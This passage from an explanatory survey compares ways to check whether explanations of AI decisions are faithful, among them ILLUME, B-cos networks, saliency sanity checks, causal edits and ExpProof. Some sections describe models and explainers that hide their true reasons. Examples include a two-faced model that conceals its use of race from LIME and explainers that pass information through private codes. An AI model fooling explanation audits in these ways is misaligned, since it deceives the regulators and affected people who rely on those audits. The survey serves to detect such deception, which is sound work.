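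Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more expertise and computing effort to build. Companies also have little reason to build them, since nobody will pay for a model made of three rules that anyone can copy. She suggests that lawmakers could require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate an interpretable model would be.

Images are a harder case, because rules about single pixels would mean nothing to people. Rudin's example is ProtoPNet, which she helped to design, and she stresses that its explanations are the model's actual computations. That is true of the step from similarity scores to species, but the scores come from a latent encoder, and Baniecki and Biecek's network actually computes its answers by comparing birds with cars. Her argument is much stronger for rules about facts that people can read than for prototype networks.

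### A readable encoding for each record

Piaggesi and colleagues keep the black box but try to make the explainer's encoder readable. An earlier method from the same group, which Bodria, Guidotti and colleagues, in *Interpretable Latent Space to Enable Counterfactual Explanations*, describe, uses one matrix for all records. Each latent number is then a fixed weighted sum of the input features. People can read such a sum, but it is too simple to follow a complicated black box. ILLUME instead gives each record x its own matrix:

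z = W(x)x

A neural network produces W(x). A simple surrogate model then learns to predict the black box's answers from z. If the surrogate is also a weighted sum, with weight βᵣ on latent number r, the two steps combine into one weight for each original feature j:

ψⱼ = β₁W₁ⱼ + β₂W₂ⱼ + …

Suppose a loan applicant has an income of 3 and debts of 2. For this applicant, the network returns z₁ = 0.4 × income + 0.1 × debts and z₂ = 0.5 × debts. The surrogate's score is 5z₁ − 2z₂. The weight on income is therefore 5 × 0.4 = 2, and the weight on debts is 5 × 0.1 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5. The score is 2 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 5. The applicant can read these weights without knowing what z₁ and z₂ mean.

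This arithmetic is exact, but misleading weights can produce the same score. Weights of 1 on income and 1 on debts would also give this applicant a 5, but would suggest that debts help. Because W(x) can differ for every record, almost any function can be written in this form with many different sets of weights. ILLUME's training therefore penalizes the difference between each weight and the slope, which is how much the latent number changes when the feature changes slightly. This penalty also keeps the weights similar for similar records.

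Piaggesi and colleagues tested ILLUME on artificial classifiers whose true reasons they knew. They compared the weights in each explanation with the true weights using cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. With four features, ILLUME scored 0.59, compared with 0.42 for LIME, 0.30 for SHAP and 0.29 for a version of ILLUME that used one matrix for all records. With 64 features, of which only 16 mattered, ILLUME scored 0.08. The other methods did no better, so all the explanations were mostly wrong with that many features, however readable they were.

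ILLUME was also tested on 18 real data sets, where the black boxes were large collections of decision trees and nobody knew the true reasons for their predictions. LIME gave the most stable explanations when records changed slightly, and SHAP did best on a measure of faithfulness. ILLUME came statistically close to the better method on both. A method scores well on this faithfulness measure if records with similar predictions get similar explanations, which could happen even if the reasons given are wrong. Once trained, ILLUME produced an explanation in a few thousandths of a second, while LIME took at least three seconds.

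When the surrogate and the black box disagree about a record, ILLUME shows the explanation for the nearest record that received the same decision and on which the two models agree. Piaggesi and colleagues call this perfect fidelity. In the artificial test with four features, the surrogate matched about 88 per cent of decisions, so roughly one explanation in eight would come from a different record. With 64 features, more than one in four would.

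ILLUME is designed for tabular data because its weights are useful only if people understand the original features. Users also can't see why the neural network produced a particular W(x). The surrogate is still a second model, so Rudin's objection to separate explainers applies to it.

### An exact summary of an image network

B-cos networks use a similar formula for images, but inside the explained model itself. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, replaced the usual weighted sum in each unit of a network with

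(ŵ · x) × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

Here ŵ is the unit's list of weights, scaled to length 1, and x is its input. The extra factor weakens the response to inputs that don't resemble the weights. With B = 2, an input with a cosine of 0.9 produces nine times the response of an equally long input with a cosine of 0.3, instead of three times. A unit responds strongly only when its weights resemble its input, so training pushes the weights towards patterns that matter for the task.

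For any one image, all the layers together are equivalent to a single matrix, W(x), and the network's output is exactly W(x)x. Developers can display the matrix row for a class as a coloured picture. Networks with ReLU units can be rewritten similarly, but their weights generally do not line up with the input as B-cos weights do. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the method to data about connected items, points this out. Ordinary networks also add constants, called biases, that W(x) leaves out. Böhle and colleagues removed the biases from their networks.

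To test the pictures, they put nine images of different classes in a grid and measured how much of the positive evidence for each class fell on the right image. For one B-cos network, the figure was 92 per cent. Integrated gradients, a common heat-map method, scored about 51 per cent on the same network.

On ImageNet, a B-cos version of one standard network was 0.2 percentage points less accurate than the original, but the gap was 5 points for a more recent design and 10.3 for the smallest transformer. Training a B-cos network from scratch also takes a lot of compute. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) showed in *B-cosification* that developers can instead convert a trained network and fine-tune it, which reaches the same accuracy 4.7 to 9 times faster. They also converted CLIP.

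An exact summary can still be hard to understand. Some B-cos networks learned to use the edges of every image to raise the scores of all classes, and then used the object to lower the scores of the wrong ones. The explanations correctly highlighted the edges, which would confuse a user who expected to see the object highlighted. Böhle and colleagues solved this by changing the training targets rather than the explanations. The summary also holds for only one image, because W(x) changes with the image, so a user who wants to know what would have changed the decision still has to test it.

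*FaCT* (2025) combines B-cos layers with a sparse autoencoder so that developers can calculate exactly how much each learned concept contributed to the answer, although naming the concept still involves guesswork.

### Does the explanation depend on the explained model?

Developers who keep an opaque encoder can start with a basic check. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the parameters of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recalculated the heat maps. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. A heat map that stays the same in these tests cannot show what the network has learned.

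Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation, which ignores negative values when it traces an output back to the pixels, failed because it produced nearly the same maps for a randomised network as for a trained one. Its maps looked like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without any training.

The result can depend on how people compare the maps. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers were randomized, but so many values had switched between positive and negative that the correlation with the original map had dropped to about zero. Someone comparing the maps by eye would have missed that change.

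The same idea works for pipelines with an encoder. A developer can randomise only the explained model and see whether the explanations remain convincing. If they do, their content comes from the encoder or the data. Heap and colleagues ran a test of this kind with random language models.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the images and the task. Guided backpropagation passed a modified test in which each image contained several objects and the task determined which one mattered. Passing doesn't show that a heat map is right, because a map can change whenever the model changes and still be wrong every time. Researchers sometimes suggest that passing proves more than this. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its heat maps changed after randomisation and presents this as a sign that they show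 what the model sees.

### Does the claimed cause make a difference?

A more direct test is to change the supposed cause and see whether the decision changes. A developer can recolour the wings if an explanation cites blue wings, and researchers can edit the activation if it cites something inside the network. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) applies this test to the reasoning that language models write out. It uses the same sparse autoencoder to describe a model's activations when the model predicts an answer and when it writes its reasoning, then switches off individual concepts to find out which the model uses.

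This catches reasons that sound right but have no effect. It can also mislead, in three ways:

- The edit may change more than intended. Dingeto found that careless edits to an NLA's text could make the share of claims that seemed to matter several times too high.
- The model may have a backup. If either of two features is enough for the decision, removing one changes nothing, although the model used it.
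- The explanation may leave out the most important cause and still pass, as the lender's misleading counterfactual would.

### Would a different encoder or evaluator agree?

Developers can look for private codes in an NLA by giving its text to a separately trained reconstructor. When Dingeto did this in the experiments with made-up stories and marketplaces, the reconstruction score of ordinary NLAs fell by 0.17 to 0.38. Reconstructors trained on differently worded texts gave nearly the same results, so unfamiliar phrasing alone does not explain the drop.

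Retraining the explainer shows how much its explanations vary by chance from one training run to the next. In Dingeto's stories, one detail was always fully readable from the activation. Depending on the run, the NLA stated it correctly between 44 and 96 per cent of the time. In every run, the reconstruction depended on how the text described this detail in 76 to 88 per cent of cases, so measuring that dependence did little to identify which NLAs often misstated the detail.

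Disagreement between runs is a clear warning, but agreement is weaker evidence that the explanations are sound. The lender's one-number autoencoder would drop x2 on every run, so every run would give the same bad advice. Comparing encoders of different designs may reveal more, as it did when Balasubramanian and colleagues' two autoencoders gave conflicting loan advice.

Developers also have to repeat their checks when the explained model changes. Dingeto found that the performance of simple probes fell to nearly chance level after the model had trained for another 1,500 steps. The information was still in the activations, and a correction fitted to activations from the old and new versions restored the probes' performance in all nine cases.

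### One false word and two tests

One of Dingeto's stories was set in a forest, but the NLA's text contained the word "market". Suppose a developer who does not know the story wants to check this word.

The developer first replaces "market" with another place and runs the reconstructor again. The score falls by 0.10, so the word affects the reconstruction. Changing the character's name, Mia, lowered the score by only 0.01, even though the name was correct. By this test, "market" looks better supported than "Mia".

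Next, the developer uses a reconstructor that was not trained on this verbalizer's texts. It interprets "market" as a market, so replacing one wrong place with another should make little difference. The word would probably fail this test, as most claims that relied on private codes did in Dingeto's experiments.

The first test shows that the word carries information to one particular reconstructor. The second helps show whether it does so through its ordinary meaning. Neither compares the word with the story. The simplest check, where possible, is still to read the source. RECAP, factuality rewards and adversarial training are used during training to try to prevent false explanations, but each covers only the facts, claims or attacks that its designers chose.

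### Holding a company to one model and one procedure

These tests are of little use to an outsider if the company can change the system afterwards. It could make decisions with one model and explain them with another, or try different settings until race disappears from the explanation. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the company to deposit the model, the encoder, the prototypes and any comparison data before it makes its first decision. If someone disputed an explanation, the regulator could run the same version again and compare the results.

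Many companies want to keep their models secret. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cryptographic alternative to disclosing them. The company first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's parameters that does not reveal them. The company cannot later pass off a different model as the one it committed to. With each decision, the customer receives an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the company did the calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers in it.

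ExpProof uses LIME, which runs the model on randomly altered copies of the customer's record. A dishonest company could choose copies that make it look good, so the company and the customer each contribute a random number, and the two numbers together determine the copies. The proof covers these copies, the model's answers and the final weights. To save time, it checks only that the weights are close enough to the best possible ones, rather than repeating the search for the best weights.

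On three data sets about income and credit, the company needed at most about 1.5 minutes to produce a proof, and the customer needed 0.12 seconds to check it. A version that starts LIME near the decision boundary took almost five minutes per proof. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units and fewer than a thousand parameters. Baniecki and Biecek's bird encoders had at least 5 million, so these times are weak evidence of how long it would take to prove an explanation that involves a large encoder.

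A valid proof shows that the company followed the stated procedure, not that the explanation is faithful. A company could commit to Slack and colleagues' two-faced model, run LIME on it exactly as promised and send a valid proof, and the explanation would still hide the model's use of race. A proof could also confirm that a network really did match a bird's eye with a car's headlight.

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that ExpProof cannot stop a company from training a model to give innocent-looking explanations. They say preventing this would require a proof of how the company trained the model, and they treat faithfulness as a separate condition. The company could also look for flattering settings before it makes the commitment, unless someone else chooses them.

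### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Failure it can prevent or reveal | Access needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short rules or another readable model | A hidden reason for the decision | Control over which model is built | Expertise and a hard search; needs meaningful features |
| ILLUME | Latent features that nobody can read | The black box's answers on a data set | One training run; tables only |
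| B-cos network | A heat map that misreports the network's calculation | Control over training or fine-tuning | Between almost nothing and 10 points of accuracy |
| Randomising the explained model | An explanation that ignores what the model learned | The model's parameters | Low, but higher if the test uses shuffled labels |
| Changing the claimed cause | A stated reason that has no effect | The ability to submit new cases, or to edit activations | At least one extra run per claim |
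| Separately trained evaluator | Private codes | The explainer's texts and the model's activations | Training a second evaluator |
| Retrained encoders | Explanations that depend on one training run | The encoder's training data and method | One full training run per comparison |
| Depositing the model and data in advance | Later changes to the model, settings or comparison data | The company's cooperation and a trusted keeper | Low, but the company has to share its model |
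| ExpProof | A different model or procedure from the one promised | Only the commitment and the proof | Up to 1.5 minutes per explanation with standard LIME and very small networks |
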